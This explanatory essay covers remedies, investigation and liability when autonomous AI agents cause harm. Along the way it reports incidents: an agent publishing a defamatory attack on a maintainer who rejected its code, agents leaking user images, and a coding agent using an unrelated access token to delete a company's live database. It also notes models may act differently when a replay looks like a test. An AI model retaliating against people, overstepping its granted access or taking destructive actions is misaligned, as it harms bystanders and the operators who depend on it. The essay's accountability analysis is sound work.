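# Remedies and guarantees of non-repetition for harm caused by autonomous AI agents

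## What full reparation consists of

In law, reparation is everything a wrongdoer owes a victim to repair a wrong. Besides money, a victim may have a claim under international human rights law to the return of what the wrong took away, medical and social care, a truthful account, an apology, and guarantees of non-repetition, which are measures meant to keep the same kind of wrong from happening again. Diplomats, judges and UN bodies developed these rules for harm that governments and armies do to people.

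The rules need some adapting when the harm comes from an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. The law does not treat an agent as a person who can owe a remedy, so the remedy has to come from the people and organisations behind it. The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the company, public body or person that uses the agent and gives it access to systems. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI was in the 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face.

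In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The change was a minor performance improvement, submitted in response to a request labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

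*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, gives his side of the affair and much of the deployer's. The deployer came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said their only response to the backlash was to tell the agent to "act more professional". They had switched between models from several developers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and they left it running for six days after the attack. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

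If the deployer had only paid Shambaugh compensation, the post and its invented facts would still be online attached to his name, nobody would have taken responsibility under their own name, and the agent could have carried on with the same instructions. Shambaugh reports making two non-monetary requests. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and he asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to keep the account as a public record. By then the harm had spread. Another part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how a reporter at the news outlet Ars Technica used AI that fabricated quotations about the story.

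### The five forms

The standard list of what a victim can claim is in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (adopted in December 2005, issued in March 2006). Principles 19 to 23 each cover one form of reparation. The right-hand column below illustrates them with Shambaugh's case.

| Form | Examples in the Basic Principles | What it could mean for Shambaugh |
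|---|---|---|
| Restitution (19): putting the victim back in the position they were in before the wrong | Return of property, restoration of employment, return to one's home | Removal of the post and correction of copies |
| Compensation (20): payment for damage that can be assessed in money | Lost earnings, lost opportunities, moral damage, the cost of legal or expert help | Payment for lost working time and for harm to his reputation |
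| Rehabilitation (21): services for people who have suffered harm | Medical and psychological care, legal and social services | Counselling, and legal help in clearing his name |
| Satisfaction (22): non-monetary redress | Disclosure of the truth, public apology, sanctions on those liable | A signed apology and release of the agent's logs |
| Guarantees of non-repetition (23) | Civilian control of the armed forces, training for police, reform of laws | No posts about named people without a human's approval |

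The Assembly was fairly exact about satisfaction. Under principle 22, a public apology includes acknowledging the facts and accepting responsibility. MJ Rathbun's apology fails that test because no person took responsibility for it, and the deployer's own statement, which Shambaugh calls half-hearted, was anonymous. Disclosure went a little better, because the deployer released the file of plain-English instructions that defined the agent's character, with lines such as "Don't stand down". But Shambaugh warns that the file may be an invention, and he has no record of what the agent did outside GitHub.

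Principle 23 needs the most rewriting because most of its eight items concern soldiers, judges, police and the protection of professions such as medicine and journalism. The items on observing codes of conduct, which the Assembly extended to "economic enterprises", and on reforming laws that contributed to the violation need little change. Only the purpose of the other items carries over, and someone has to work out the equivalents for the software and the firm that runs it.

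Under principle 15, each form of reparation should be proportional to the gravity of the violation and to the harm suffered. These can differ, as when a moment's carelessness does enormous damage. The principle also requires a state to provide reparation for acts and omissions attributable to it. A person, company or other entity that is liable should provide the reparation itself, or repay the state if the state has already done so.

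When a deployer hides, the person harmed still counts as a victim, because principle 9 doesn't require anyone to have identified the perpetrator. Under principle 16, states should also try to set up programmes of reparation and assistance for cases where the liable party is unable or unwilling to meet its obligations.

### How far the Basic Principles reach

The Basic Principles are an annex to a resolution, not a treaty. The Assembly recommended that states take them into account, and the preamble expressly states that they create no new legal obligations. The drafters aimed to set out methods for carrying out duties that states already had.

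The text also covers only gross violations of human rights law and serious breaches of humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The Assembly left "gross" undefined, but the usual examples are torture, summary killing, enforced disappearance and slavery. What happened to Shambaugh is far less serious, although it certainly involves a human right, since article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against unlawful attacks on their reputation. Most of what goes wrong with AI agents, such as a leaked file, a defamed stranger or a payment to the wrong account, also falls well below the threshold.

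In some cases human rights law applies directly because a state is involved. A police force, army or benefits office that deploys an agent can hardly deny responsibility for the agent's actions. If the result is a gross violation, the Basic Principles apply unchanged. States can also be responsible for failing to act. Principle 3 requires them to take measures to prevent violations and to investigate them, so a government that knew private agents were doing grave harm and left people unprotected could be in breach of that duty. For lesser violations, human rights treaties still give victims a right to an effective remedy, and regional human rights courts order many of the same measures.

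The deployer will usually be a private firm or an individual, and the five forms then apply only by analogy. Whoever designs the remedy can use them as a checklist, asking under each one what the victim has lost and what would redress it. How much is due depends on the gravity of the harm. If an agent deletes a folder and the firm restores it from a backup within the hour, it may owe only an explanation. If an agent's actions lead to a death, restitution is impossible and the other four forms all apply.

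Civil courts can issue injunctions and sometimes order a retraction, but they usually award damages, which would have left Shambaugh roughly where he was. That weakens the objection that ordinary civil law already deals with software accidents. A human rights lawyer might also object that this approach borrows the vocabulary of atrocity for such accidents, which is a good reason not to call every mishap a violation. The Assembly allowed reparation to vary with the case, since under principle 18 victims should receive the five forms "as appropriate and proportional".

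### From states to companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply more directly to companies. They are also not binding law, but they cover businesses of every size. Under principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business partner, the company may help but need not provide the remedy itself. The commentary on principle 25 lists familiar remedies: apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, sanctions and guarantees of non-repetition.

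The Guiding Principles also contain a way of judging gravity that suits the analogy. The commentary on principle 14 judges the severity of an impact by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character", or roughly how bad it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. In an incident from September 2026, OpenAI's agents posted links to 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, without the company's knowledge, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online* (Pandey, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that most of the images were down and that it was still investigating. The scope is small, but the scale depends on what the images showed, and whether the harm is irremediable depends on who copied them before they came down. OpenAI could therefore owe some users much more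 than the short explanation that would be enough for others.

Principle 31 sets eight tests for a grievance mechanism outside the courts, meaning any regular procedure through which people can complain and seek a remedy. A legitimate mechanism has the trust of the people it is for. It is accessible if they know about it and can get help in using it, and predictable if the steps, rough timetable and possible outcomes are public. An equitable mechanism gives complainants reasonable access to information and expert advice, and a transparent one keeps them up to date. Outcomes have to be compatible with human rights, and whoever runs the mechanism should use the complaints to prevent new ones. The eighth test, engagement and dialogue with the people who use the mechanism, applies only to mechanisms that a company helps to run. A company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also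 decide the outcome alone, so it should seek agreement through dialogue, and an independent third party should adjudicate if the two sides fail to agree.

Accessibility is likely to be the hardest of these for AI companies. Shambaugh was a bystander. He had no contract with anyone involved and could not tell which developer's model had written the post, so a help desk for paying customers would not have helped him.

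Even a mechanism that passed all eight tests could provide poor remedies. In a later report on access to remedy, United Nations experts noted that the Guiding Principles set criteria for grievance mechanisms but do not explain what makes a remedy effective. The five forms of reparation are the obvious candidate to fill that gap.

### Stopping a wrong and preventing the next one

The General Assembly listed measures to end a continuing violation under satisfaction, alongside apologies and memorials. Four years earlier, the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, had separated ending a violation from reparation in its articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under article 31, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury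 it has caused, material or moral. Article 30 covers the state's future conduct, requiring it to cease the wrongful act if it is continuing and to offer appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require".

The Commission's arrangement suits AI agents better, for two reasons given in its commentary, printed in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*. First, restitution is limited by proportionality, but cessation is not. By analogy, a deployer could argue that rebuilding a victim's lost data would cost far more than the data were worth, but not that switching off a harmful agent was too expensive. Second, cessation protects everyone who relies on the rule, not only the injured party. A private settlement with one victim should therefore not let a deployer keep the agent running.

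Cessation and restitution can look identical in practice. The Commission's example is the freeing of hostages. Taking down a leaked image also does both, since it ends the exposure and restores some of the lost privacy. Neither remedy stops the agents from posting more images. Article 30 addresses future breaches in two ways. First, the duty to cease extends to a series of separate breaches that suggests more will follow. This is relevant to OpenAI, since Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images were far from the only episode. Second, the article provides for assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. In the Commission's usage, an assurance is normally verbal, while a guarantee involves something more, such as preventive measures. One of the Commission's precedents comes close to regulating a company. In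 the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, the tribunal specified measures that a smelting plant had to adopt to prevent future fumes from crossing the border.

The Commission nonetheless regarded guarantees as rather exceptional, and it chose flexible wording because states had sometimes made abusive demands for them. In its view, states most often seek them when restoring the earlier situation would not protect the injured state well enough. After repeated demonstrations against the US embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson wrote that "Expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection."

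With AI agents, the cause of the harm was often already present in the earlier situation. A deployer can shut one agent down while the same model goes on running in thousands of others. If the fault lies in the model, the circumstances will nearly always call for a guarantee of non-repetition, but they may not if it lay in one deployer's careless settings and the deployer has changed them.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered a demand for guarantees of non-repetition in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001). It ruled in June 2001, a few weeks before the Commission adopted its articles. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German nationals who had lived in the United States since childhood. In 1984 an Arizona court sentenced both to death for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. Nobody had told them of their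 right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to contact the German consulate, and by the time they found out, US procedural rules barred them from raising it. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. It executed Walter on 3 March, the same day the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution.

Germany wanted an assurance that the failure would not happen again, and an effective review of any conviction tainted by a similar one. The United States replied that such an assurance had no precedent in the Court's case law and that it could not promise never to fail again. It also pointed to its existing measures, which included over 60,000 brochures and 400,000 pocket cards for police and other officials, training programmes, and a permanent office in the State Department. Germany answered that apologies and leaflets could not remedy executions.

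The International Court of Justice (2001) held that an apology was not sufficient. It accepted unanimously that the American commitment to carry out the programme met Germany's request for a general assurance, but conceded that the programme could not rule out another failure, since "no State could give such a guarantee". It also held, by fourteen votes to one, that if German nationals again received severe penalties without having learned of their consular rights, the United States would have to allow review and reconsideration of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing. The Commission remarked that the Court did not discuss the legal basis for assurances of non-repetition.

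The approach in LaGrand is workable for AI companies. No developer can guarantee that a model will never misbehave again, but it can commit to particular measures and accept a known consequence if they fail. The commitment to measures is the weak part of the judgment. Germany had submitted a list of nationals detained since 1998 who claimed that nobody had told them of their rights. The United States called the list misleading, and the Court accepted the US programme of measures without ruling on whether it worked or requiring progress reports. An AI company could meet that standard by announcing new safeguards in a press release. A consequence fixed in advance is harder to satisfy with words. In a case like Shambaugh's, an agent that attacked a named person a second time might lose its permission to publish anything.

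## Establishing what the agent did

A rule that revokes an agent's permission to publish after a second attack works only if somebody can show that the agent wrote both. Even after the deployer came forward, Shambaugh could only estimate a 75 per cent probability that the agent had written the one attack he suffered. The rest of the remedy also depends on knowing what the agent did. A deployer cannot restore deleted files without a list of what the agent deleted, and an apology has to state what the deployer is accepting responsibility for.

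### The duty to investigate

In *The Right to a Remedy and Reparation for Gross Human Rights Violations* (2018), the International Commission of Jurists, an NGO of judges and lawyers, calls a thorough investigation the first component of an effective remedy. States must also investigate private wrongdoing, and the European Court of Human Rights has extended the duty to accidental deaths, including industrial accidents in which the authorities may have been negligent. A government would therefore be in a weak position if it opened no inquiry after a company's agent contributed to a death. For lesser harm, such as a defamatory blog post, the deployer, the developer or a regulator will usually be responsible for investigating, but the same standards are worth applying.

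The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras that the duty to investigate is one of conduct, not result, so a state can meet it with an inquiry that was capable of finding the truth but did not. The inquiry must be prompt, thorough, impartial and independent, and the authorities must open it without waiting for a complaint.

Human rights bodies have insisted that investigators be independent of those they investigate. The European Court faulted the British Royal Military Police's investigations into the deaths of Iraqis because the police were not operationally independent of the military chain of command. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected a Sudanese inquiry whose members were police and security officers. A company safety team that answers to the chief executive has much the same problem. OpenAI was investigating the leaked images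 itself, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion led to an outside inquiry.

Victims also have a right to the truth. It began in the law of armed conflict, with the right of families to know what had happened to missing relatives. In a case against Uruguay, the UN Human Rights Committee held that the mother of a disappeared woman had a right to know her daughter's fate and was herself a victim. The Committee later applied the right to human rights violations in general. The International Commission of Jurists says that states owe the truth to society as well as to the family. A confidential settlement may satisfy one victim of an AI agent, but it leaves the public without an account of what went wrong.

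When an agent causes harm, it is quite possible that nobody knows what happened, whereas in disappearance cases somebody usually knows the truth and hides it. The deployer may have been asleep, and the developer may never have heard of the deployer. Questioning people will then yield little, so the inquiry will depend on records that someone may be about to delete.

### Preserving the records

Investigators need four things from the moment of the harm:

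- the action log, which lists each command, message and payment with its time and result;
- the exact model version, because developers sometimes update or withdraw models behind an unchanged name;
- the instructions, including any notes the agent kept for itself between tasks;
- the permissions, meaning what the agent could open, send or spend.

Someone also has to stop the agent, but a hurried shutdown can destroy evidence. It is safer to cut off the agent's access and copy everything before anyone resets or repairs it. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a company to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

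Retiring the model version before investigators have examined it would be like disposing of a body before an adequate autopsy, which UN principles on unlawful killings forbid. If the deployer rents the model over the internet, only the developer holds the weights, so the request to preserve them has to reach the developer quickly. Investigators should also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

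The same UN principles require removing suspects from any position of power over witnesses and investigators. For an AI agent, this means that the engineer who configured it should not be the only person able to edit its logs. Records held by others are valuable for the same reason. Shambaugh had only those that GitHub held.

### Reconstructing the sequence

The next step is to build a timeline that identifies the source of every entry. Suppose a letting agency gives an AI agent access to its email, tenant files and bank account, and the agent pays a tenant's €1,800 deposit to a stranger.

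| Time | Source of the record | What happened | What people had allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Email provider | The agent opened a message, supposedly from the tenant, giving new bank details | The agent could act on outside email |
| 09:04 | Agency's own log | The account number in the tenant's file changed | Nobody had to confirm new bank details |
| 09:05 | Bank | The agent paid €1,800 to the new account | Payments under €5,000 needed no approval |

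The right-hand column separates the agent's conduct from the human decisions that made it possible. For each harmful step, the inquiry should ask who gave the instruction, who granted the permission, and who saw a warning or would have seen one if they had looked. These answers are needed, though not enough on their own, to decide who has to pay.

The 09:04 entry is the weakest because it comes only from the agency. The agency blames the agent for believing a fraudulent email, while the tenant suspects an employee of changing the number by hand.

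Asking the agent to explain an earlier action will not help much, because the model generates a new text, which may be plausible but wrong. Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence, if the log holds it, though it can also leave out what drove the action. The people who configured the agent, however, should answer questions in person. In cases about killings by the security forces, the European Court of Human Rights has found written statements from those who took part insufficient.

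### What a replay can prove

The agency might offer to give the same model the same email and see what it does, but this cannot reconstruct what happened. A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it may act differently each time it gets the same task. Websites and inboxes will also have changed since the event, and the model may behave differently if the replay looks like a test.

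If investigators run 100 replays and the agent changes the account number in 7 of them, the true rate of such changes could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3 and 14 per cent. Investigators cannot tell from these figures whether the agent changed the number in the run that caused the harm or whether an employee intervened.

The tenant's lawyer might argue that a 7 per cent rate makes the employee the likely culprit. To test this, investigators run another 100 replays with the number already altered, as an employee would have left it, and the agent pays the stranger in 95. If the inquiry initially thought the two explanations equally likely, the odds are now 7 to 95, and the probability that the agent made the change is about 7 per cent. If the inquiry instead had good reason to think that tampering by staff was fifty times less likely than a mistake by the agent, the odds become 350 to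 95 (50 × 7 to 95), and that probability rises to about 79 per cent. The replays are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from what the inquiry believed beforehand. A record from the maker of the tenant database, showing which login changed the number at 09:04, would be better evidence than any number of replays.

An agent may have made a mistake even if no replay reproduces it. If a fault appears in 1 run in 100, then 100 replays will all miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An agent that handles 500 such emails a month would still make about five such mistakes.

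A replay can differ from the log even when the log is accurate. If an agent repeats its original choice 95 per cent of the time at each of 40 independent steps, only about 13 per cent of replays will reproduce the whole sequence.

Investigators could replay MJ Rathbun's task with and without the line "Don't stand down" and count the hostile posts. A large difference would show that the instruction made an attack more likely, though not that it caused this particular post. That finding would still help prevent another attack.

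### Questions from victims, and publication

Victims have a right to take part in an investigation as far as their legitimate interests require. According to the International Commission of Jurists, they can give evidence, challenge other evidence and see relevant information, with legal aid if they need it. A court may accept a delay in access if early disclosure would endanger the inquiry. Under the UN principles on unlawful killings, the family can insist that a doctor or other qualified representative be present at the autopsy. The tenant in the invented case should likewise be able to send an expert, at someone else's expense, to the replays and propose some of the runs.

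Victims also ask questions that engineers do not think of. The tenant may want to know whether the stranger now has her address, while an engineer would want to know why the agent misread the email.

The final report should be public and describe the events, the evidence and the methods. For an agent, this means including the timeline with its sources, the replay settings, every result, even the inconvenient ones, and the gaps in the logs. The published version should omit personal data and details that would help someone repeat the attack.

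### Reporting duties in December 2026

An authority can investigate only what it hears about. Three laws deal specifically with incidents involving AI.

| | EU AI Act, article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
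| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, so a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model can be one. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report of a serious incident and finish it later. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer has to report instead, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, that September (*Commission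 issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the summer 2026 amendments.

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They kept article 73's starting date but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then it is hard to see which company article 73 binds. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The amendments also postponed the Act's requirements that high-risk systems record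 events automatically and that companies keep the logs, so for now European law may require an incident report without having required the records that would support it.

The Omnibus strengthened the investigators. Some providers, including those whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, will send incident reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, instead of to national authorities. The AI Office can order these companies to give the Office access to their systems and to retain data, and can impose daily penalties on those that refuse to submit to an investigation. It can act on a complaint from a member of the public, but the new rules give access to the Office's file to the company under investigation, not to the person who complained.

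Article 55 of the Act already obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A leak like OpenAI's may also fall under EU data protection law, which generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator.

New York's law changed before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 while complaining of obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a negotiated replacement that is closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the replacement defines large developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year, instead of by computing power. The deadlines still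 differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states' laws are meant to warn governments. They would not help most people harmed by an agent, and they do little for a victim's right to the truth. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. Shambaugh's case and the leaked images fall outside it. Members of the public can file reports, but the law gives them no right to sue and exempts incident reports from public records requests. The public will get only an annual summary of anonymised incidents, starting in 2028. Smaller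 developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Blame-free inquiries and inquiries that can punish

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation and keeps it separate from proceedings about blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brings in engineers from the airline and the manufacturer but excludes anyone representing claimants or insurers. Courts may not admit the Board's report in a suit for damages. People have less reason to hide a mistake when they do not expect their statements to be used in court.

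Candour is probably less important for investigating AI agents than for investigating air accidents. A flight recorder does not capture what a pilot was thinking, so investigators need the pilot to talk, but an agent's actions mostly leave a written trail, if someone has kept it. Candour is still the best way to find out why a manager set the payment limit at €5,000, or who dismissed an earlier warning.

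Victims have good reason to want more than a blame-free inquiry. Under human rights law, an investigation must be able to identify those responsible and, where appropriate, lead to their punishment. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that a truth commission in Chile did not meet the state's obligations, partly because it lacked the power to establish who the perpetrators were. A blame-free inquiry therefore cannot be the only inquiry into a death, though it may well be enough for a misdirected deposit, provided the tenant gets her money back.

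Courts can admit factual reports by investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but not the Board's conclusions about cause. An inquiry into an AI agent could divide its material in a similar way, giving victims and courts the logs, timeline and replay results while protecting what staff said in interviews.

Trade secrets are easier to handle in a blame-free inquiry, because the company's engineers are already taking part and the report rarely needs proprietary detail. An inquiry that can lead to sanctions has to compel disclosure. The Inter-American Court has held that state authorities cannot cite official secrecy to withhold information from investigators, and a company's claim to commercial secrecy is surely no stronger. Secrecy can justify redacting the published report. New York has a sensible rule for the safety documents that developers publish. A developer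 that redacts one must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

The bigger difficulty is that the developer holds the evidence and may be the only party able to run the model. A blame-free inquiry without legal powers depends on the developer's cooperation, which tends to stop when the facts are embarrassing. The NTSB avoids this problem because it can subpoena evidence for its blame-free inquiries. In either kind of inquiry, outside experts should run the replays on the developer's machines, or at least watch.

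Missing records matter most when sanctions are at stake. Investigators writing a blame-free report can name a probable cause and say how uncertain they are, but a court that needs proof may have to let the company off, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem with deaths in custody, where only the state knows what happened, so it expects the state to give a convincing explanation. Civil courts and regulators could do the same with AI agents. If the letting agency cannot produce a reliable record for 09:04, they could presume that its agent or its staff made the change unless the agency proves otherwise.

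## Deciding who owes the remedy

In late April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud service in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete the storage volume holding the data. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on an Anthropic model, and PocketOS deployed it.

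Even a complete timeline would not settle who owes what. One could blame PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could read it, Cursor for letting the agent use it without being asked, Anthropic for the model's behaviour, or whoever decided to store the backups close to the data. But the car rental firms first needed their records back, and only someone with a copy could supply them, whether or not that party was to blame.

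### Fault and the ability to act

Liability law tends to merge the question of who is at fault with the question of who can put things right. It can do so because its usual remedy is money, which anybody can pay. Most other parts of a remedy, however, depend on who performs them.

The developer, the deployer, the user or the state could owe the remedy. A user here is someone who gives a task to an agent that someone else has deployed. A person who sets up their own agent, as Shambaugh's attacker did, is a deployer. A company such as Cursor, which builds an agent on another firm's model, can change the agent's software but not the model.

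| Part of the remedy | Developer | Deployer | User | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Can cut off a model it hosts, but not downloaded copies | Can shut the agent down and withdraw its access | Can cancel the task | Can order the others to act |
| Restore what was lost | Seldom holds the data | Can restore backups and retract messages | Can return money or files received | Can correct public records |
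| Explain what happened | Holds the model version and perhaps records of requests | Holds the logs and permissions | Knows what they asked for | Can compel disclosure |
| Compensate | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay, within their means | Can pay or set up a fund |
| Rehabilitate | Can pay for care | Can pay for care | Can seldom do much | Can provide care and legal aid |
| Acknowledge | For faults in the model | For careless settings | For harmful instructions | For poor supervision |
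| Prevent a repeat | Can retrain the model | Can narrow permissions | Can change the instructions | Can change the rules |

A sensible approach is to have the party at fault, or the party liable under any stricter standard the law applies, pay for the remedy, and to assign the work to whoever is able to do it. If a deployer's careless settings caused a leak, the developer might still have to hand over its request records, and the deployer would pay for that work.

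Courts already order companies that did nothing wrong to help remedy harm in some cases, even though this burdens them. British internet providers had to block websites selling counterfeit Cartier goods, although they were innocent of the counterfeiting, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the trade mark owners should bear the cost. With an AI agent, the party at fault should pay instead of the victim. The order must also be proportionate. If a letting agency's AI agent misdirected €1,800, retraining the model would be disproportionate if a rule against using unconfirmed bank details would be enough.

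Without such an allocation, victims tend to be sent back and forth between firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies supply chains in which several firms contribute to one AI product. It describes a "nobody's fault" environment, where the downstream firm blames the model and the model's provider blames the way the firm integrated it. A model update can introduce an error that the deployer does not know about and cannot reverse, and poor records then make it hard to find who can fix it.

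One common answer is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide it among themselves. This works well for money, but Anthropic cannot revoke a password that only PocketOS controls, so a court order should name a party for each task.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, shows the risk of designing a statute only around payment. Under the bill, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The victim still gets paid, but the court may lose authority over the only party able to withdraw the agent's access.

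Contracts can cause the opposite problem by leaving the cost with a firm that cannot repair the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms with little ability to test or fix the model. Its template product liability bill would void such clauses. The Institute for Law & AI recommends some limits on developers' use of indemnities, along with a duty to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. The duty to respond is the more unusual proposal because it would cover the developer's conduct as well as its financial liability.

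Users' responsibility is the least settled. A user who types an ordinary request into a company's agent is hardly at fault, but one who tells it to harass someone clearly is. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let people appoint agents to act for them online, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

### What the state owes

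Armed men in civilian clothes abducted Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in the Honduran capital in September 1981, and he was never seen again. In Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority. It held that Honduras would have been responsible even without that proof, because its authorities had failed to act. A state can be responsible for a private person's crime "because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing it or responding to it, even when nobody has identified the culprit.

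Due diligence requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations, to investigate those that occur, to punish the people responsible and to ensure that victims receive adequate compensation. A violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to prevent it. In 2006, in a case about a paramilitary massacre at Pueblo Bello in Colombia, the Court held that the duty to prevent applies only if the state knew of a real and imminent danger to a particular person or group and had a reasonable chance of averting it.

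Despite that limit, a government might still be responsible when a stranger's agent harms somebody at random, because the European Court of Human Rights has a different line of cases on dangerous activities. In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it, two years after an expert report warned the authorities. The court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities. Families did not need to show that officials had foreseen a danger to them in particular.

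A state that licenses a dangerous agent would therefore find it hard to deny that it owes a remedy. Suppose a health ministry approves an agent to adjust drug doses in hospitals, ignores a test report showing overdoses, and a patient dies. This closely resembles the rubbish tip case, and the ministry would owe the family a remedy for its own failure, in addition to whatever the hospital and the developer owe.

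Toleration is harder to judge. A government cannot have ignored a risk it had never heard of, but this excuse weakens with each incident. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. This is evidence that the government knew of the risk. Whether a warning is a reasonable response depends on what the government does when a company ignores it. The harm must also affect a human right, which is easy to show for a death or a leaked private photograph but difficult for a company's lost database.

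The United States has signed but not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Inter-American Court cannot rule against it. The Inter-American Commission can still examine complaints under an older declaration, but it can only make recommendations. In 2011 it found that the United States had failed to act with due diligence when police in Colorado did not enforce Jessica Lenahan's restraining order against her husband. He had abducted their three daughters, and the girls were killed.

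Governments can also be deployers. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that New York City's chatbot MyCity told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city directly owes the remedy for that kind of error, whether or not it exercised due diligence.

### What the law provides besides damages

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a company that makes an AI system must, as its manufacturer, pay for harm caused by a defect even if the company was not careless. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside another firm's agent, can also be liable. A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control.

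Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. PocketOS therefore could not claim. Shambaugh could not claim for the harm to his reputation, and the tenant whose deposit went to a stranger could not claim because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Compensation is the only remedy, but the procedure can help establish the truth. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

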